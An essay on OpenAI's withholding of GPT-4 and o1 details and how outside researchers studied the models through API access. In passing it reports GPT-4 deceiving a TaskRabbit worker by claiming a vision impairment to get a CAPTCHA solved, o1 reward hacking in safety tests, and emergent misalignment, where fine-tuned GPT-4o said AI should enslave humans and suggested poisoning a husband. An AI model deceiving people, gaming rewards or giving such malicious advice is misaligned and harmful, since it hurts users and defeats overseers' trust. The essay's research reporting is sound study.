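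In the best-known example, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at copying themselves.

ARC could not fine-tune any version of the model, and it did not have the final one, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that a reliable judgement would need both fine-tuning and the final version. This admission undercuts the reassurance the test offered, but outsiders can use it to decide what access to ask for next time.

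OpenAI released software called OpenAI Evals with GPT-4. It runs test questions through a model and lets the user inspect each result. OpenAI invited people to contribute new tests. The Hugging Face researcher's review, *GPT4*, calls this invitation a "limp" effort to trade the community's work for access to the model. The review also calls the technical report "a dud from a scientific perspective", but ranks the system card among the best resources OpenAI had released because other developers could use it to plan their own safety tests.

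### The defence and the critics

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the secrecy in two interviews that week and gave competition as the main reason in both. *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent's article in The Verge, quotes him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected that to change as models became capable of more harm. He also told Kahn that OpenAI mainly did not want rivals to replicate GPT-4 quickly, and that safety would matter more for later models. The GPT-4 report lists both reasons without ranking them.

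When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever replied, "We were wrong," and argued that open-sourcing a technology makes no sense if it is going to become extremely powerful. This doesn't quite address the complaint, because OpenAI had never released GPT-3's weights either. GPT-4 was less open because OpenAI didn't explain how it trained the model, as it had with GPT-3. Sutskever did see merit in letting more people study these models, and Vincent notes that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that purpose.

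Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, a data-mapping company, wrote one of the most widely shared criticisms. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Schmidt (2023) argued that people need to know which biases are in the training data before they can decide where a model should not be used. OpenAI's earlier disclosures had let outsiders check for such biases, but it gave them no comparable description of GPT-4's data. For GPT-2, OpenAI had revealed that it chose web pages by their upvotes on Reddit, and it later used that collection as a standard for filtering GPT-3's data. Other people recreated the collection from the description. Nomic mapped the copy, and Schmidt reported that awful material was very easy to find in it.

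Some other critics were more sympathetic to OpenAI. William Falcon, who ran the software company Lightning AI, accepted that a business may keep secrets but called the decision a "bad precedent", because outside researchers would struggle to propose fixes when the model went wrong. Jess Whittlestone, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, thought OpenAI's reasons were good, but told Vincent that individual companies should not be making such decisions and that independent third parties should have a larger role.

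### How far safety explains each omission

OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-4, so withholding its details did nothing to stop people from misusing GPT-4 itself. The safety argument has to be about other models, which rivals might build sooner or more carelessly if they had those details. The system card partly supports this argument. It describes "acceleration risk", the danger that companies will race each other and let safety standards slip, and says that OpenAI hired forecasters to estimate how the launch would affect it. They predicted that waiting another six months, or announcing the model more quietly, would reduce the risk. OpenAI did neither, at least not to the extent the forecasters had considered. The system card doesn't mention any forecast about publishing technical details.

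On the safety argument, the architecture and training method are the most important details to withhold, because exact settings and a list of failed experiments could save a competitor months. Competitors would also want these details most, so there are both commercial and safety reasons to withhold them, and outsiders can't tell which led to the decision.

The argument is weaker for the compute and the number of weights. A rival could use these figures to plan a budget but could not learn from them how to train the model. They are also useful for oversight. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and nobody outside OpenAI and its partners knows for certain whether GPT-4 exceeded that threshold.

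There were safety reasons both to withhold and to disclose the training data. The exact mixture might help a competitor, but a broad list of sources, like the one in the GPT-3 paper, would have let outsiders look for the gaps and biases that worried Schmidt. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid lawsuits, though it did not give this as a reason. Artists were already suing Stability AI, whose image generator was trained on a public dataset that people could search for their own work. Schmidt suspected that OpenAI was hiding its data partly to make such lawsuits harder, and *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) also raised legal liability as a possible reason. Sutskever told The Verge that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of weights. He did not reply when asked whether he could rule out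 pirated material, which is suggestive but doesn't prove that OpenAI was trying to avoid lawsuits.

It is hard to think of any safety reason for withholding what the human raters earned or which countries they lived in.

### Leaks and estimates

Outsiders tried to estimate the figures OpenAI withheld. The Hugging Face researcher's review, *GPT4*, repeats an estimate from Twitter that training took about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. If that many chips ran for 90 days at half their top speed of 312 trillion operations a second, they would have performed about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a hundred times as many as GPT-3 needed. The 90 days and the half speed are also guesses.

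In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz said in a podcast that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion weights each, or 1.76 trillion in all. In July SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry, reported that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion weights in 16 "experts", used two of them for each token, and was trained on 13 trillion tokens. Nvidia encouraged the rumour in 2024 with a slide that labelled a model "GPT-MoE-1.8T", where MoE stands for mixture of experts, this kind of design. OpenAI has confirmed none of this. The accounts roughly agree on the total but not on the number of experts, and they may share a source.

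If the SemiAnalysis account is right, it shows how misleading a bare model size could have been. A mixture of experts leaves most of its weights idle on any one token. SemiAnalysis put the number in use at about 280 billion, which gives

6 × 280 billion weights × 13 trillion tokens ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations

Someone who knew only the total size, 1.8 trillion weights, and the number of tokens would have got 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations from the same calculation, more than six times too many.

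### Google's reports before and after

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, said at the time that research on large models seemed to be entering a "proprietary" phase, with other companies following OpenAI's example (Vice, *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*). Google's publications over the next nine months fit his prediction.

In April 2022 Google described its PaLM model about as fully as OpenAI had described GPT-3. The paper gives 540 billion weights, 118 layers, 780 billion training tokens and the share of the data from each source, with social media conversations making up half. Training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, by the rule of six operations per weight per token. Google's technical report on PaLM 2, in May 2023, withholds the model's size and architecture, but says that the largest version is significantly smaller than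 the largest PaLM and took more compute to train.

CNBC soon reported, citing internal documents, that PaLM 2 had 340 billion weights and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Those figures imply about 7.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, which fits Google's hints, though Google did not confirm it. The PaLM 2 report was still a little more open than OpenAI's, because it gives the compute for its small scaling experiments in operations rather than as fractions of the final model's compute.

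Google's December 2023 report on Gemini gives sizes only for the two smallest versions, which have 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion weights and can run on a phone. For the larger Pro and Ultra versions, it names the types of chip used and lists the kinds of data, such as web pages, books, code and video, but not the amounts.

The timing makes it doubtful that Google was copying the GPT-4 report. According to The Washington Post, Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff in February 2023 that the company would hold back research papers until it had turned the work into products. That was a month before GPT-4 came out and about three months after ChatGPT did. ChatGPT's popularity gave Google a reason for secrecy regardless of how OpenAI wrote its reports.

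Meta became less open about its training data during 2023. Its LLaMA paper, in February, lists seven data sources and the share of each. Its Llama 2 paper, in July, gives the number of tokens but describes the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Competition alone doesn't explain this change well, because Meta was letting people download the weights. Fear of lawsuits is at least as plausible, since authors had begun suing AI companies over their books by then.

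### Transparency scores since 2023

Six companies appear in every edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, with these scores out of 100:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Mean of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

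The index can't show how the GPT-4 report affected the industry, because its first edition appeared in October 2023, seven months after the report. It has no scores from the years when OpenAI and Google were publishing their models' sizes.

The mean then rose by 21 points, the opposite of what one would expect if everyone had been copying OpenAI. But that rise is also hard to interpret, because for the 2024 edition the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports instead of relying on public information, and many companies disclosed new information as a result. OpenAI, which the index still scored on GPT-4, gained one point.

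The new criteria explain part of the fall in 2025, but Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI's 2025 entry, which covers its o3 model, scored zero on how the company acquired its training data, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. OpenAI had described the data as public information, information from partners, and material from users and human trainers, which is hardly more specific than the description in the GPT-4 report two years earlier.

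The companies' scores have also changed by very different amounts. Between 2024 and 2025 Amazon lost two points and Meta lost 29, while IBM reached 95, the highest score in the index's history. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. This counts against any single cause, including the example set by GPT-4, though a company can choose to follow a rival.

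Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose much the same information. Anthropic disclosed all but two of the items OpenAI did, as well as some that OpenAI didn't. The two companies sell similar products to similar customers, so they could have arrived at the same policy separately. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, also finished close together in the middle of the 2025 ranking, with only DeepSeek among them. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low score but see little to gain from a high one. A company with those incentives would probably have kept its model's size secret even if OpenAI had published GPT-4's.

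## Alignment research on GPT-4 without its details

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's design and training method but sold access to the finished model. In July 2023 it opened the GPT-4 API to all existing developers with a record of successful payments, and said it was working on letting customers fine-tune the model. Outside researchers could then send GPT-4 as many questions as they could pay for and measure how its answers changed between versions, but OpenAI did not tell them what it had done to the model.

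### Whether GPT-4 got worse

The same month, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered through its API. In one test, they asked the model whether a number, such as 17077, is prime, and told it to think step by step. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Journalists wrote headlines asking whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save money, which the company denied.

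In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University replied that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model has a capability if it can do the task at all. Its behaviour is how it responds to a particular prompt, which fine-tuning can change a great deal. They also noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answers "prime" would get full marks without doing any arithmetic.

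Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always classified them as prime, and the June version almost always classified them as composite. The written working contained little actual checking. For 19997, the March version listed the primes it needed to check, did no divisions, and concluded that none of the primes divided the number.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy on the combined test fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June. Since half the numbers were prime, the overall score is the average of the scores on primes and composites. If the scores on the original primes stayed the same, the scores on composites follow:

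March: 2 × 84.0 − 97.6 = 70.4 percent

June: 2 × 51.1 − 2.4 = 99.8 percent

The June figure fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of a model that calls everything composite, but the March figure does not fit a model that calls everything prime, probably because the two teams used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. Most composites are much easier to identify. Between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of them are even or end in 5, so a model that recognized only those and called every other number prime would score close to 70 percent on a random selection. The March version probably had a modest skill that the June version did not show.

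The June version often ignored the instruction to think step by step. Its average answer to the prime question shrank from 638 characters to about four. Another test asked GPT-4 to count "happy" numbers, which reach 1 if one keeps replacing the number with the sum of its squared digits. Chen and colleagues ran this test with and without the instruction:

| GPT-4's accuracy on happy numbers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
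|---|---|---|
| Not told to reason in steps | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Told to reason in steps | 83.6% | 35.2% |

Without the instruction, the June version did slightly better. It lost almost all the benefit of writing out its reasoning, which supports the view that GPT-4's response to an instruction had changed. Proving that the ability itself survived would have required finding a prompt that got the June version to match the March score. Narayanan and Kapoor did not report one in their reply.

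Some of the other declines came from how the researchers scored the answers. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted dropped from 52 percent to 10 percent because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version passed 70 percent of the problems, compared with 52 percent for the March version. In another test, they told GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets, and its success rate fell from 99.5 percent to 0.5 percent. The June version used the brackets but consistently capitalised the first letter of the answer.

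The results on safety are harder to interpret. GPT-4 directly answered 21 percent of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5 percent in June. With a popular jailbreak prompt added, the rate fell from 78 percent in March to 31 percent in June. The researchers guessed that OpenAI had added a stronger "safety layer". That could be a separate filter, in which case the model behind it might still answer as many of the questions as before. An outsider who sees only the final output cannot easily tell whether OpenAI added such a filter or retrained GPT-4 itself to refuse more often.

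Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also relied on a guess that pretraining was too expensive for OpenAI to repeat, so a model's capabilities should stay about the same while regular fine-tuning changes its behaviour. This is plausible, but would be wrong if OpenAI had swapped in a smaller or compressed model, as some users believed. OpenAI could have settled most of this by stating whether both snapshots came from the same base model and were the same size. A description of the new fine-tuning data would also have helped test Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that some versions had seen more questions about primes and others more about composites.

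Better information from OpenAI would not have fixed Chen and colleagues' test, though, which used only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor found that flaw because Chen and colleagues had published their data and OpenAI was still serving both snapshots. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had got weaker, but thought the lack of release notes "may be the biggest story here".

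### Withdrawn models and unknown test data

Four months earlier, OpenAI had nearly withdrawn Codex, a family of code-writing models that many researchers were using. On Monday 20 March 2023, it announced that it would shut Codex down that Thursday. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, published in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI Snake Oil (since renamed), counted 96 papers with Codex in their abstracts. Without the original model, a researcher who fails to repeat a result on a newer one can't tell whether the paper was wrong or the models differ.

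The Codex family included code-davinci-002, the base model that Conjecture's researchers were using that same month in their tests of mode collapse. OpenAI suggested switching to GPT-3.5, but it would have been useless for these tests because it had already been fine-tuned.

OpenAI partly backed down. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*, it responded on Twitter, "We didn't realize how much people liked this model," and promised to keep supporting Codex for researchers. They had to apply through a form, with no published criteria, for access over an unspecified "limited period of time". OpenAI's status page entry *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) shows that the model was still running on 2 June.

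AI Snake Oil warned that OpenAI kept snapshots for only three months, but the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 remained available until 26 March 2026. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice, and Codex was still in beta when OpenAI withdrew it. Now that the March snapshot is gone, nobody outside OpenAI can repeat Chen and colleagues' comparison.

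Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, was another problem that outsiders could only work around. OpenAI had checked GPT-4's exam questions for overlap with the training data, but nobody else could repeat the check. In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed contamination as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models, along with sensitivity to prompt wording and uncertainty about what a test measures.

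To avoid testing a model on questions from its training data, researchers usually write new questions or find recent ones. For their coding test, Chen and colleagues took the 50 latest easy problems from the programming site LeetCode. The first public solutions to these problems dated from December 2022, and OpenAI had said that most of GPT-4's pretraining data ended in September 2021, so the problems were probably not in the March version's training data. But OpenAI did not describe the data behind the June update, which could have included them. There is no evidence that it did, and GPT-4 may well have improved at coding, but an outsider can't rule out that contamination explains part of the rise from 52 to 70 percent.

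### Studies from inside OpenAI

OpenAI's own researchers could use GPT-4's base model, train it with any method they liked and look at its activations. In December 2023 they published a study that required using the base model and choosing how to train it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) investigated how well a strong model can learn from a supervisor that makes many mistakes, as people might when models become too capable for them to supervise reliably.

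There are no superhuman models to test this on in general, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They first trained it on correct answers to a task. Next, it labelled new examples, making some errors, and they trained a larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

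recovered share = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the weak labels, and "ceiling" is the same model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60 percent, the student is 75 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, the large model has recovered three quarters of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. It would recover none of the gap if it only copied its supervisor.

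The students consistently did better than their supervisors, but ordinary fine-tuning left them well short of the ceiling. On data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, they typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Burns and colleagues concluded that methods like RLHF may work poorly for superhuman models without further research. They got better results on language tasks by adding a term to the loss:

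loss = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), f̂(x))

CE is cross-entropy, which is large when a prediction differs from its target. The student's prediction is f(x), the supervisor's label is w(x), and f̂(x) is the student's prediction converted to a definite yes or no. α is the weight given to the student's own predictions, so a higher value makes it easier for the student to disagree with the supervisor where the supervisor is wrong. With this change and a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks.

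Outsiders could not have run this study on GPT-4. They lacked base models in a range of sizes and ChatGPT's human comparison data, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not let customers write their own loss function. OpenAI released code for the basic experiment that works with open models such as GPT-2. Academics could use it to test the idea, but not to check the results on GPT-4.

In June 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of GPT-4's activations. One activation vector can reflect many concepts at once, so they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild each vector from a small number of learned "features":

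z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

The vector x holds the activations at one point in GPT-4. W_enc turns it into a score for each feature, TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W_dec adds up the directions of the remaining features. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Because only a few features are active at a time, people can often work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

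The largest autoencoder had 16 million features but still missed much of the information in GPT-4's activations. When the team replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. OpenAI released the training code, autoencoders for the small GPT-2, and an online viewer that included features from GPT-4. It did not release the GPT-4 autoencoder, which would have been of little use to outsiders without access to GPT-4's activations.

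### Emergent misalignment

A surprising outside finding about this family of models came from a group that had none of this access. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at the non-profit Truthful AI were studying whether models can describe their own tendencies. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, on examples of risky choices, and the models then described themselves as bold and risk-seeking. The group next fine-tuned models on insecure code.

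Researchers assembled 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security vulnerability. Nothing in the examples mentioned the vulnerability. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on these examples through the API, then asked it to rate the security of its own code from 1 to 100. It gave its code a 15 and its own alignment a 40. These ratings made the researchers curious, so they asked it about other subjects.

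The fine-tuned GPT-4o refused a request for a napalm recipe. But when asked for three philosophical thoughts, it said that AI should enslave humans, and when a user complained about a husband, it suggested poisoning him. It gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the original GPT-4o gave such answers to the selected questions 0 percent of the time, and that the fine-tuned version wrote insecure code in over 80 percent of its coding answers. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

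*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two control experiments that helped narrow down the cause. The effect did not appear when the group fine-tuned models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The first control rules out fine-tuning on code in general as the cause. In the second, the assistant still wrote vulnerable code but had a good reason to, which suggests that the model was responding to the apparent intention behind the code. Models that the group had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests gave far fewer malicious answers to innocent questions than the models trained on insecure code. The effect also appeared when the group trained models on sequences of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

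Betley and colleagues did not need to know how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o, because they compared the model before and after a change they had made themselves. They chose the data for that change and could repeat the comparison with different data. Chen and colleagues also compared two versions of a model, but OpenAI had made the change between them and not described it.

Missing details limited one of the group's conclusions. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini hardly showed it at all unless the researchers asked for code. Evans thought larger models might be more vulnerable. But OpenAI has published neither the sizes of these three models nor their training data, and they probably differ in much more than size. Results from open models, whose sizes are known, make size look less decisive, and later researchers have found the effect at a range of scales.

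The group posted its paper in February 2025. *Nature* published it in January 2026 as "Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment". By then, other teams had produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. Researchers at Imperial College London got malicious answers 40 percent of the time from models trained on such data.

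### The search for a cause

Betley's group said it had no full explanation. OpenAI's researchers were well placed to look for one because they could study GPT-4o itself. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ran the same 44 questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and looked for the features whose activity had risen most.

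The team picked ten features from the top 1,000 that affected misalignment most strongly. They tested a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model was working. Adding the strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The feature sometimes became more active before the models' answers showed any misalignment, so a developer might be able to use it as an early warning.

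Wang and colleagues also had a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. When OpenAI fine-tuned this version on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to narrow fine-tuning that erodes a model's safety training, but this version should have had little safety training to lose, which suggests that erosion isn't the whole explanation. When the team instead used reinforcement learning to reward versions of OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers, the one without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary one, so safety training may still offer some protection.

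Outsiders could not repeat these experiments on GPT-4o, because its API does not return activations and OpenAI does not offer the version without safety training. Several groups used open-weight models instead. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe earlier work by Turner and colleagues, who produced the effect with a very small change to a model. They froze all its original weights and trained only a rank-1 adapter, which changes one layer's output like this:

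Wx → Wx + s(a · x)b

W is the layer's original weight matrix, and x is the layer's input. Training adjusts only the vectors a and b, while s is a fixed scale. For any input, the adapter can only push the output along b, by an amount that depends on how closely x matches a. Turner and colleagues reported that b changed direction sharply at one point in training, which seemed to mark when the model became misaligned.

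Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce this on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, saving the adapter every five training steps. They trained the model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. They found a sharp turn in the first phase but not in the later ones, and the turns did not reliably coincide with changes in the model's behaviour.

In Rao and colleagues' experiment, about 40 examples of good advice at first seemed to realign the model, which then stayed aligned even when they gave it more bad advice. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and once they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. Wang and colleagues had also found that as few as 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment in GPT-4o after training on insecure code. Rao and colleagues used a different model and different data, so their result does not refute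 that finding, but it is a reason to check the length of the answers before relying on this kind of retraining.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted how aligned a model's answers to each test question would be after narrow fine-tuning, using only its activations on those questions before the fine-tuning. The prediction worked with activations from the base model as well as the instruction-tuned one, so pretraining may already partly determine where misalignment will appear.

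| Study | Model | Access needed beyond questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o | Fine-tuning through the API |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, o3-mini | Activations, pretraining data, versions without safety training |
| Rao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | The adapter's weights during training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Open-weight models | Activations before and after fine-tuning |

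The cause is still in dispute. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) list three kinds of explanation: a latent misaligned persona, the intention implied by the training data, and properties of the training process. They argue that nobody can test these explanations against each other while the evidence for each comes from different models, data and code. To make results comparable, they fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets with the same settings and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination.

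Models with almost the same score on Betley's original questions often had quite different faults. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the variation could be chance. Their scoring uses only a model's answers, so someone could apply it to GPT-4o through the API. But answers alone can't confirm the persona explanation, which is about what happens inside a model.

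### The case for access beyond the API

Stephen Casper, who also led the 2023 survey of RLHF's faults, made a general case for giving auditors more access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The paper points out that auditors can't try every possible input, so they can show that a fault exists by finding a bad answer, but can't rule out faults by finding none. The choice of questions can also mislead, as the 500 primes did. Auditors who see only outputs also can't study a model separately from the filters around it, which is the problem Chen and colleagues had with GPT-4's refusals.

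Their main example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model treats conservatives and liberals differently. An auditor limited to questions and answers can compare replies for bias, while one with access to the model's activations can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model will not adjust its answers to the user's politics, though not proof, since a better classifier might succeed.

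Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. These can reveal causes of a model's behavior that its internals do not, such as an unrepresentative group of human raters. Developers worry that weights and trade secrets will leak, so the paper suggests an API that runs an auditor's analysis on the company's servers without letting the auditor copy the weights. Auditors could also work on the company's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites.

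The best defense of studying outputs is in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit. It argues that outputs, unlike a description of the training, are concrete evidence about the actual system. The same test works on models of any design and carries less risk of a leak. Researchers can also repeat questions easily, which is rarely possible when auditing human decisions. On this view, anyone who asks for deeper access should explain which questions need it.

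The paper goes too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. They reflect how one version behaved with certain prompts, and GPT-4 behaved quite differently three months later. Its challenge to explain what deeper access is for is fair, though, and the work on GPT-4 suggests that the answer depends on the research question. Outsiders needed only outputs to discover that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but they would have needed OpenAI's records to learn why. To test the persona explanation on GPT-4o, they would need its activations, which an API could supply without OpenAI releasing the weights.

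Emergent misalignment is harder to count as evidence for either side. Betley and colleagues found it without seeing GPT-4o's weights, but they had to fine-tune the model first and could not have found it through questions alone. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as a white-box technique and cite OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 as an example of how a company can offer it without handing over a model. When OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs in January, outside researchers will no longer be able to use the service for new versions of Betley's experiment.

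## OpenAI's o1 in 2024: a hidden training method and hidden reasoning

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through problems in a long chain of thought before answering. Users could not read this chain of thought, whereas researchers who studied GPT-4 through the API could read everything that model wrote. OpenAI also said very little about how it had trained o1.

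### What OpenAI said about the training

The main account of o1's training is OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It describes a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that "teaches the model how to think productively using its chain of thought" and calls the process "highly data-efficient". According to OpenAI, o1 learned through this training to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first failed.

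Two graphs show o1's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students. Accuracy rises with the amount of reinforcement learning in one graph and with the time the model spends thinking in the other. Both plot compute on a logarithmic scale without absolute figures, so readers can see that more compute helped but not how much OpenAI used, as with the scaling graphs in the GPT-4 report.

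The announcement doesn't name the algorithm, give the model's size or describe the problems o1 practised on, though "data-efficient" suggests that OpenAI didn't need an enormous number of them. The most important omission for alignment research is whether OpenAI rewarded correct answers, good reasoning or both. OpenAI mentioned "interesting instances of reward hacking" in its safety tests, meaning that the model had found ways to score well without doing the task as intended, and referred readers to the system card for the results. An outsider would have needed to know what OpenAI rewarded to investigate whether the training had encouraged reward hacking.

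Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates OpenAI's first convincing results with the method to mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. That was months after the GPT-4 report and more than a year before the public saw o1.

### Why OpenAI hid the chain of thought

ChatGPT users saw only a model-written summary of o1's reasoning. API customers didn't get the reasoning either, but they paid for it. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, reported that OpenAI billed the hidden tokens as output and that OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 of them for a question suited to the model. At o1-preview's price of $60 per million output tokens, a question that used the whole allowance would cost $1.50. A thousand such questions would cost $1,500, almost all of it for text that only OpenAI could read.

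OpenAI listed three factors behind its decision to hide the model's reasoning: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. It explained only the third in any detail. If the chain of thought is legible and faithful to how the model reaches its answers, OpenAI could search it for signs that the model is manipulating a user. For this to work, the model must be free to write anything there, so OpenAI "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto" the text. OpenAI also didn't want to show users reasoning that lacked this training.

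This is a good argument for leaving the reasoning alone, but a weaker one for hiding it. If the public could see the reasoning, embarrassing screenshots might have tempted OpenAI to train the model to write more presentable thoughts, which would be less useful to a monitor. But that risk doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't show the reasoning to a few vetted researchers under an agreement. They could have tested whether the reasoning is faithful, which the whole argument assumes.

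Competitive advantage explains more of OpenAI's decision to hide the reasoning. Willison took this reason to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on o1's reasoning. This kind of copying, called distillation, lets a developer reproduce some of a model's abilities without knowing how its maker trained it. The worry was reasonable, since *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) reported in November 2024 that it had surpassed o1-preview using "simple distillation". The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) later called chains of thought a prime target for copying, though the forum represents the companies with the most to lose from such copying.

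User experience is the least convincing of OpenAI's three reasons for hiding o1's reasoning. Few people want to read thousands of words of rambling calculation, but OpenAI could have shown the text only to users who clicked a button.

OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages and said it had tried to make up for some of them by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in its answers. That helps someone who wants a better answer, but a researcher looking for signs of manipulation is more interested in the ideas the model leaves out.

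### Warnings to users who asked

Within days of the release, OpenAI emailed warnings to some users who had asked o1 about its reasoning. The emails said their requests had been flagged for "attempting to circumvent safeguards", according to Landymore's Futurism article *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, which drew on reporting by Ars Technica. ("Strawberry" was o1's code name.) PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity* quotes the message as also threatening "loss of access to GPT-4o with Reasoning" after further violations. A week after the release, Business Insider's *Don't ask OpenAI's new model how it 'thinks'* (2024) also reported that users risked a ban.

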